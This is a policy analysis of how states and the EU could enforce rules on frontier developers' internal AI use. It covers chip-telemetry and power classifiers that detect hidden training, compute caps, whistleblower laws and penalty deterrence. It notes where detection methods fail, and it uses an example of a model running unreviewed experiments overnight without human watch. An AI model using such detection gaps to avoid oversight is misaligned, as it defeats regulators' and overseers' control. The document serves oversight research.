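Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report routinely, including temperature, power and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. They collected the readings once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the non-training runs as training. At that rate, a cluster running 10,000 non-training jobs a month would produce about 306 false alarms a month.

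Measuring a chip from the outside removes the need to trust the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it was not trained on.

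In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a chip's supply current to check whether it was doing only the work its operator had declared. He recorded the current during permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged readings that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, with false alarms in 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and Kimpson tested it on one chip with a model far smaller than any frontier model.

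Power readings from a whole building are harder to interpret because many jobs share one meter. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. Their method found at least 96% of ordinary training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, but they tested it only on simulated data. Other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it.

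These results are impressive, but rules on internal use rarely depend on whether a workload is training or inference. In the running example, the model's own work is inference and the experiments it launches may include training. Both are normal on a research cluster, so even a perfect classifier would not reveal that the review was unsigned. Classifiers would be much more useful for enforcing a rule that certain chips must never train models, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

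### When the developer owns its data centers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider records how many it supplied and when, and the state could subpoena the provider for figures that the developer did not write. A developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider keeping such records, and it runs the scheduler, the storage and the software that collects chip readings. Google is both a frontier developer and a cloud provider, so even a bill for its own researchers' computing would be an internal document.

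Rahman and Tajdari make the same distinction for chip readings. A cloud provider can collect them from its customers' jobs, but a regulator monitoring a chip owner would need chips with built-in protection to guarantee that the readings are genuine. An outside probe avoids this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp write that it requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. SB 53 gives California no right of entry.

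The owner's electricity supplier would still have records, but ordinary utility meters typically store a reading every 15 minutes or hour, while Kimpson and colleagues need at least two readings a second. A monthly electricity bill could reveal an undeclared data center, but not an overnight computing job.

### California's SB 27

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make computing records central to enforcement. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with Attorney General Rob Bonta's support. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would check the reports.

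The bill would also impose two limits, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). One would cap the share of computing that a company can use for AI systems that build more capable successors. The other would make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, but did not name them. Becker also said the cost of the evaluators was still undecided.

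To show a breach of the cap, the state would need a complete account of the month's computing and the purpose of each large job. Suppose the cap limits research to 40% of computing, and a developer uses 1,000 units: 430 for research, 420 for customers and 150 for risk mitigation. The research figure includes 50 units that a model spent looking for flaws in the code that will train its successor. The developer is over the cap at 43% if those units count as research and under it at 38% if they count as risk mitigation, but the job records are the same in both cases. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) therefore concludes that enforcement needs a meaningful distinction between safety research and research that makes models more capable.

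Accounts of the bill also differ on what the cap covers. Focal News describes a cap on self-improving AI, while Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, describes limits on AI research and development in general. An experiment that people designed and ran would count under Mowshowitz's description but perhaps not under Focal News's. Under the narrower cap, the state would have to prove whether people or AI led the work, so it would need usage logs as well as job records.

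Another weakness of a cap on a share is that a company can lower the share without doing less research. If the company in the example used 200 more units to serve customers, its research would fall from 43% to about 36% of the total. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who supports other parts of the bill, worries about fractional caps.

Evaluators could examine a random sample of jobs rather than every one, giving large jobs a higher chance of selection, and trace each sampled job to its usage logs and to the people who requested it. They could then estimate how much computing the company had put in the wrong category. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that researchers need substantial computing to test ideas at scale, which makes their work easier to detect. It adds, however, that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of computing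 holds back frontier research.

The waiting period would be much easier to enforce than the cap, which requires complete records for a month, because a single dated job can show that a company used a model too early. The bill would need to define when the wait starts, since training produces many saved versions of a model and a developer could argue about which one was "new". If the law imposed a 30-day wait from the final version, and the company in the running example saved that version on 1 March, the model could not help train other models until 31 March, with or without a signed review. The job record from 3 March would give the date, and the engineer's instructions in the usage log would show whether the experiments involved training another model.

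## Reliance on whistleblowers

Officials can use job records to prove a breach only if they have a reason to request them, and for most internal use that reason would have to come from someone who works at the company. A widely used definition from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) describes whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people who may be able to do something about them. This includes an engineer who complains to the head of research as well as one who calls the Attorney General, but only the call gives the state information it can use to enforce the rules.

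### From seeing a breach to telling an official

A tip can lead to a case only if someone sees the conduct, recognizes it as a breach, has a lawful way to report it, decides that reporting is worth the risk, and reaches an official who can act.

| Step | In the running example |
|---|---|
| See the conduct | The team's engineers know. The cluster's administrators might notice the overnight jobs. The head of safety doesn't know. |
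| Recognize a breach | The witness must know that the framework requires a signed review and that nobody has signed it. |
| Report it lawfully | California law protects an employee who tells the Attorney General. |
| Judge the risk worth taking | The engineers would be reporting their own team for a lapse that harmed nobody. |
| Reach an official able to act | The Attorney General can subpoena the job records and sue. |

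The people who know most about the breach have the least reason to report it. A report is more likely to come from a member of the safety staff who finds experiment results dated 5 March while preparing the review in mid-March, and asks which model produced them.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of the five steps has an even chance of succeeding for any one witness. The chance that this witness's knowledge leads to action is then 0.5^5, or about 3%. If ten people know and each acts independently, the chance that at least one person's knowledge leads to action is about 27%, and if only three know, it is about 9%. Colleagues on one team share loyalties and fears, so the real figure for ten people is probably lower.

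Employees who are willing to raise concerns may still not take them to a public official. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. The letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to avoid delaying the release. If that account is right, the employees saw the problem but reported it only within the company.

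### Whom the state laws protect

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who makes certain disclosures. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that this definition excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address those risks. The legislature chose this limit, since the bill still protected all of a developer's employees in April 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the running example, the final act protects the head of safety but probably not the engineers, even though the engineers have the information and the head of safety doesn't.

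SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, but it also protects those who report that the developer has violated the act itself, as Luskin notes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are therefore inaccurate when they write, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, that the act protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. Protection for reporting violations matters more for rules on internal use, because a late signature breaks the framework, and therefore the act, without creating a catastrophic risk.

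Protected disclosures can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, they must tell officers and directors about the reports, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Anonymity may offer little protection in the running example, since a manager who knows that four people ran the overnight jobs can guess who complained.

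An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for a court order and legal fees. Luskin notes that the act doesn't specify back pay or damages, which are usual in whistleblower law. The rule on proof is more favorable to employees. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps because an employer can nearly always name some other reason. The rule was already in the April 2025 bill.

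The narrow definition of a covered employee also does less harm than it seems to, at least in California. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports information that they reasonably believe discloses a violation of law. A breach of the framework violates SB 53, so this older law would protect an engineer who told the Attorney General about the three weeks. It does not protect contractors, or employees who fear a danger that no law forbids. Engineers may not know this, because SB 53 requires developers to explain the new rights only to covered employees.

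From January 2027, the Attorney General must report anonymized figures each year on the disclosures received from covered employees. These figures will be the first official count of how many people use the law.

Illinois's whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They include an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already has these features, though Davis Wright Tremaine lists them in describing the Illinois provisions as going further. Illinois adds access to its attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and California has its own hotline. Illinois companies have no duty to follow a framework until 2028, so an employee who reports a skipped review in 2027 would not be reporting a breach of that duty.

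New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state may still protect more people than California does. Section 740 of its labor law covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor who maintains a developer's research cluster, for example, would have more protection in New York than in California.

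### Europe and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, covers contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act. The Code of Practice treats not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

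In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets people who work with model providers report suspected breaches anonymously, in any EU language. The Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but protection from retaliation comes from the national laws that implement the EU whistleblower directive, and a company that fires someone in California would dispute that those laws apply. The report would also have to concern a breach of the AI Act, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to internal models.

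In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the best chance of getting a vote on the protections. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of them. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

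Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. It would also bar companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. Complaints would go first to the Department of Labor, which already handles retaliation complaints under workplace safety law. Luskin describes the original bill as covering contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say the defense amendment added them.

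The bill would have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the government before the Hugging Face attack. It would help less in the running example. As introduced, the bill covers violations of federal law and failures to respond to a serious danger. The team in that example broke a promise that only state law enforces, and the review found nothing alarming.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main gaps |
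|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors, outside auditors, most engineers |
| California Labor Code | Any employee who reports a suspected violation of law | Contractors; dangers that break no law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covered employees, from 1 January 2027 | No framework duty to report on until 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No one | State labor law fills much of the gap |
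| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, applicants | Doubtful for people who work outside the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees, and contractors in at least one version | Breaches of state law that pose no serious danger |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

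OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but would not give specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs.

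The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to monitors. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

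Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what an employee shared. But OpenAI has published no evidence, so its staff have no clear way to know which conduct led to the three losing their jobs.

SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. The House Democrats call them "apparent whistleblowers", but their letter describes normal work with outside groups, not a report of a legal violation, and the act doesn't protect disclosures to METR or to a researcher at Redwood. This gap is serious now that evaluators work inside the companies. An assessor who wants to know whether a model ran unattended needs engineers to talk freely, and an engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job over how he talked to METR may say less.

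It is unclear how far this has happened. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". All of them are parties to the dispute, and nobody seems to have surveyed the staff who remain. The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors in November. By the letter's count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing frontier AI development. This suggests that many staff will speak up as a group, though signing a petition is far less risky than reporting one's own team.

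### How much insiders reveal

The best evidence on what employees expose comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. People outside the company exposed most of the frauds, but many of them would have little evidence about internal AI use, because it produces no public accounts, customers or share-price movements to study.

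In 82% of the cases where the whistleblowing employee's name became known, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or cut their responsibilities.

These figures cover only discovered frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many stay hidden. They used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors and brought them unusual scrutiny. Afterward, more frauds that predated the collapse came to light at those companies than at others. Assuming that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference suggests that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times.

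If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This understates how many they could expose, because they might eventually have reported some of the frauds that others found first. Even so, these figures are not evidence that a regulator could rely on employees alone.

### Paying informants

Financial rewards appear to increase the share of frauds that employees expose. The federal False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in industries where such suits were not available. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

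Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits, but also that the government joined a larger share of them and that more ended in settlement. This suggests that the rewards did not mainly attract worthless claims, which would have had the opposite effect.

The state AI laws, the EU directive and Grassley's bill as introduced offer whistleblowers no reward. Copying an existing program would not help much under current penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of sanctions, but only when those sanctions exceed $1 million, and the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Even without that threshold, a 30% share would be $300,000 at best. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2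 million in vested equity when he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but he could not have known it would. For rules on internal use, a fixed reward large enough to replace lost pay would make more sense than a share of a small fine.

### Whether enforcement can rest on insiders

Relying on insiders costs the state almost nothing until a tip arrives, and officials then know where to look. An engineer can explain that the jobs on 3 March were real work and that nobody was awake to watch them, which the job records alone would not prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information. Insiders have also exposed misconduct in other technical fields where regulators saw little, including employees of the blood-testing company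 Theranos.

Whistleblowers also influence lawmakers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites Semafor's sources, who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. But a researcher can resign over a general fear about where AI is heading, which isn't enough to enforce a framework because the state needs someone to name a specific model and date.

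Few people can report violations of rules on internal use. A team running an unreleased model may have only a handful of members, which makes anyone who reports easy to identify. Many hold equity in the developer. A typical fine against the developer would hardly affect the value of that equity, but employees dismissed for reporting could lose shares they have not yet received. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it does not compensate them for lost shares.

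AI also reduces the number of people who witness a breach. In the running example, engineers gave the model its instructions and knew it was working overnight. If another AI agent had assigned the work, perhaps no person would have seen the breach, and even strong legal protections can't produce a tip when there are no witnesses. Automated monitors may do some of the watching instead. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. But those alerts go to the company's own staff, so the state would still depend on one of them to pass the information on.

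## Penalties and whether they deter

Suppose an engineer in the running example does call the Attorney General, and the job records prove the breach. The company would face a penalty, but it deters only if the prospect of it would have changed what the company did in March.

### What each law can impose

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
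| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation (an earlier version of the bill had $10 million) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (originally $10 million and $30 million) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who brings the case | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, which sets the fine itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
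| Fault needed for a breach of duty | None stated | None stated | None stated | Intent or negligence |
| Daily fines | None | $1,000 a day for missing or false registration | $1,000 a day for missing or false registration | None |
| Order to stop the conduct | Not in the act | Not in the act; an amendment removed it | Not in the act | Commission can request safeguards or withdrawal from the market |

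California and New York both cut their penalties tenfold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains New York's cut as a move toward California's figures. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called even $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to fix a breach before any penalty. Such a grace period would be reasonable for a missing web page, but in the running example it would probably cancel the penalty, because the head of safety signed the review before anyone outside the company knew it was late.

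New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *SB0315* both rule out private lawsuits under the acts. In New York, Illinois and California, a case therefore depends on the attorney general deciding it is worth the cost. The California Legislature estimated that hiring staff to enforce SB 53 could cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, so a fine for a harmless lapse might not cover that cost.

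The EU's maximum fine is far higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it applies to any large developer. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission misleading information or denies it access to a model. But Wilson Sonsini notes that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

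### Becker's model and the running example

The usual starting point for judging a penalty is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. In his model, a person breaks the law if doing so promises more than any other use of the same time and resources. For a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, this becomes a simple test. The company complies if

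p × F > G

where p is the chance that it is caught and fined, F is the fine, and G is what it gains from the breach.

A company that is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected penalty, p × F, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. Halving the chance while doubling the fine therefore deters it equally well. Because catching offenders is expensive and a fine only transfers money, Becker concludes that the cheapest policy for such offenders is to catch very few and fine them heavily. California is unlikely to detect violations involving internal use, but it lacks the heavy fine that would compensate.

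To apply the test to the running example, assume that p is 5%. This is a guess at the combined chance that the breach is detected, the Attorney General decides to sue and the breach is proved. The gain is harder to guess. A low figure counts only the team's wages. If eight engineers cost $10,000 a week each and would otherwise have sat idle for three weeks, the breach saved $240,000. But the company presumably valued getting the results sooner at more than the wages saved, so for a second figure, assume that getting them three weeks sooner was worth $5 million.

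To deter a breach, a fine must exceed the company's gain from it (G) divided by the probability of detection (p). If p is 5%, the fine must exceed $4.8 million for the low estimate of the gain, $240,000, and $100 million for the high estimate, $5 million. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. At a 5% chance of detection, its expected cost is $50,000, so it would deter only breaches worth less than that. If the gain is $5 million, the fine would not deter the breach even if detection were certain, because the company could pay it and keep $4 million.

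### One violation or hundreds

SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but does not specify how to count violations. The model worked for 21 nights. If it launched 30 jobs a night, which is another assumption, it launched 630 in all.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum fine in California | Expected cost at 5% | Deters a $240,000 gain? | Deters a $5 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
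| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $50,000 | No | No |
| Each night | 21 | $21 million | $1.05 million | Yes | No |
| Each job | 630 | $630 million | $31.5 million | Yes | Yes |

How a court counts violations therefore matters more than the tenfold cut that lawmakers argued over. Its effect also depends on how likely a fine is. If the court counted each night as a violation, raising the chance of a fine from 5% to 25% would bring the expected cost to $5.25 million, just enough to outweigh the larger gain.

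In New York the total could be higher, because each "subsequent" violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. Counting each night as a separate violation would give a maximum of $61 million. But the act does not specify whether "subsequent" covers the second night of the same episode or only a violation after an earlier case.

The company would argue for a single violation, and it has a good textual argument in New York and Illinois. Both legislatures wrote a fine "for each day" into the rules on registration and left those words out of the rules on frameworks. The company couldn't make this argument in California, because SB 53 has no daily fine. The Attorney General there could point to consumer-protection cases, in which judges have been willing to count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing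 of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

But those communications reached patients and doctors, while the late review harmed nobody. A judge would be unlikely to approve hundreds of millions of dollars for it, because SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and the state and federal constitutions forbid excessive fines. Counting each night as a separate violation seems the most the state could realistically hope for.

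The EU avoids this problem because its maximum fine rises with the company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. At a 5% probability of being fined, the expected cost is up to €30 million. The Commission must consider how long the infringement lasted, but it doesn't have to count nights or jobs. The larger doubt is whether the AI Act covers the three weeks at all.

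Becker's test also treats the company as one decision-maker, but in the running example the team gained by catching up with its schedule, while the company would pay the fine. A fine of any size won't deter an engineer who has never heard of SB 53. But a large fine can lead managers to spend money on a control, such as software that blocks jobs from a model without a signed review.

### Why firms often comply anyway

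Many firms break far fewer rules than Becker's test predicts. *Regulatory dealing* describes this puzzle in American environmental law. Firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying.

The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups, and inspects one more often and fines it more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into this stricter group. It then complies both to avoid a heavier fine and because complying can return it to the lenient group. A regulator with a small budget can get more compliance this way than by treating every firm alike.

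In the running example, if a first finding led to two years of close supervision, the staff time and delays might cost the company $20 million. A 5% chance of that finding would then add $1 million to the expected cost of the breach, twenty times as much as a single maximum fine adds.

The state AI laws contain only part of this mechanism. New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine for later violations, but California does not, and none of the three laws requires more frequent inspection of past offenders. An attorney general could informally do something similar by sending regular subpoenas to a company that had already violated its framework, or by requiring outside monitoring in a settlement.

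Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, moving participants between two inspection groups according to their records. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model in which people calculate imperfectly fitted the results. Companies with legal departments may calculate better than laboratory participants, but the engineers who start the jobs may not.

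There are other explanations. In *regulatory dealing*, an agency tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. For example, California's Attorney General might overlook a late signature at a company that reports its incidents fully. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe research outside economics that stresses social norms and a corporate culture of compliance. Such norms probably matter at AI developers, some of whose staff joined because they worry about the technology, but norms are weakest when a team is behind schedule and sees a missing signature as a formality.

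Harshness toward repeat offenders also has a drawback. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that, under the Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed it at infrequent violators. Threatening these firms took few enforcement resources because they seldom broke the rules, so regulators seldom had to carry out the threat. The firms were not more sensitive to punishment overall. If frontier developers mostly keep their promises, a credible fine for a first violation may be more useful than a tripled fine for the next one.

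This environmental evidence offers only limited reassurance about internal AI use, because Harrington's puzzle concerns violations that the regulator saw and mostly let pass. A factory that knows the agency is watching may comply to stay on good terms with it. But a team running a model on a private cluster has no reason to think anyone is watching, and undetected breaches don't go on the company's record.

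### What extra inspections did in Gujarat

If the problem is a low chance of detection, the obvious remedy is to inspect more. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where the same researchers also ran the experiment on pollution auditors. In a sample of 960 industrial plants, the regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group. For the extra visits, it chose plants at random instead of picking the ones it suspected.

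Inspectors found more violations on the extra visits, and the regulator cited the inspected plants more than twice as often. But it was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and the plants only slightly improved their compliance. The regulator kept its severe sanctions, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, which inspectors rarely found on the random visits. The researchers estimated that the visits the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, because they were much better targeted.

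Detection alone, then, does little to deter violators who expect only a warning. The running example is a modest breach of the kind the Gujarat regulator would have cited but not punished. The finding about targeting applies less directly, because a state with a handful of large developers could inspect all of them. The hard part would be choosing which models and teams to examine inside each company, and a tip from an employee would help far more with that than another routine visit.

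### Orders to stop

New York's original act let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The amended act and the penalty sections in California and Illinois mention only fines.

However, all three acts leave remedies under other laws intact. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, and the state is seeking an injunction as well as civil penalties in its suit against OpenAI. A breach of SB 53 is unlawful, so the Attorney General should also be able to seek an injunction when a developer breaks its framework. In New York, a company could oppose an injunction by arguing that legislators removed that remedy on purpose.

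An injunction would come too late to stop the three weeks of unattended work, but it could prevent a repeat. For example, the court could order the company to block jobs from unreviewed models and report on whether the block works. That would be worth more than $1 million to the state, because it would change what the next team can do.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure. It can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and legal representatives. It can request safeguards if its own evaluation of a model has raised a serious concern about systemic risk. It can also request that a model be restricted or withdrawn from the market, but this wouldn't affect a model that was never on the market. Only the power to request safeguards could plausibly cover unattended internal use, and the Commission must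 evaluate the model before using it. A developer that ignores a request can be fined under Article 101.

### Contracts, investors and reputation

None of these laws creates a license that an official could suspend, but a developer can lose money in ways that no AI law sets out.

Private customers can leave without waiting for an official finding, but a US federal agency that wants to bar a contractor for serious misconduct must base the decision on evidence and let the contractor respond. A court judgment or an admission therefore makes barring a contractor much easier. An agency that depends on one of a few frontier developers may also be reluctant to lose it.

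Investors in a listed company can sue if it knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to them and the shares fell when the truth became public. They don't need an official finding first. The sums can be far larger than any fine in the state laws. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its shares costs investors $10 billion. But news of one late signature would hardly move the price, and a company that never said it had followed its framework may have made no false statement. Investors might argue that the framework itself was a false statement, but the company would describe it as a plan. The state acts don't count falls in share value as property damage when defining a catastrophic risk, but this doesn't limit suits under securities law.

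A developer's reputation can also suffer without a finding, as OpenAI's did when the Midas Project published its complaint. But reputational damage is an uncertain deterrent for this kind of breach. A 2005 study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate loss of reputation. Polluters mostly harm people who are not their customers, and the same is true of a developer that takes risks with an internal model, since its customers get the product they paid for.

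The public would also have to hear about a violation. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and employees' reports to the state from public-records requests, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions for companies' reports. Workplace regulators sometimes publicize violations, but the AI laws give officials little to publicize other than a lawsuit. Starting in 2028, published audits in Illinois could also disclose violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits must describe material deviations from the act, so customers and investors could read about a skipped review before any attorney general had sued, if the auditor considered it material.

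## Investigations and lawsuits after an incident

Officials can look for breaches before anything goes wrong, as the EU's AI Office did in August when it wrote to more than 30 companies, or they can wait for an incident and investigate its cause. American enforcement against AI developers has mostly followed incidents. After an incident, officials know which company to question, roughly when the trouble happened and what records to ask for. A breach that causes no trouble doesn't prompt this kind of investigation.

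### What investigators can compel

Before suing, California's Attorney General can use subpoenas to get documents and question witnesses under oath. A witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury.

A lawsuit adds discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Lawyers can demand internal messages, send written questions and take depositions, which are interviews under oath. In California they can also demand to enter the other side's property and inspect or test what is there. A lawsuit can therefore give officials access to a developer's offices, which SB 53 itself does not. The company may object that a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome. Judges often keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never see much of what the state finds.

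| Tool | When the state can use it | What it could show in the running example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Before or during a lawsuit | The job records and the signed review | A company may answer thinly until a court orders more |
| Sworn testimony | Before or during a lawsuit | Whether anyone was watching overnight | Witnesses may not remember |
| Discovery | After suing | Messages about the missed schedule | The state needs grounds to sue first |
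| Duty to preserve evidence | Once a lawsuit is foreseeable | Logs that the company would otherwise delete | It can't bring back deleted logs |
| Technical inquiry | When the company agrees or a court orders it | What the model did each night | It usually depends on the company's cooperation |

In California, a company must preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which a state appeals court held in 2023 to mean probable, not merely possible. Judges can fine a company that destroys evidence after that point, or let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company. They can also order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to do this with ChatGPT output logs in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against it. The order applied to new logs for more than four months.

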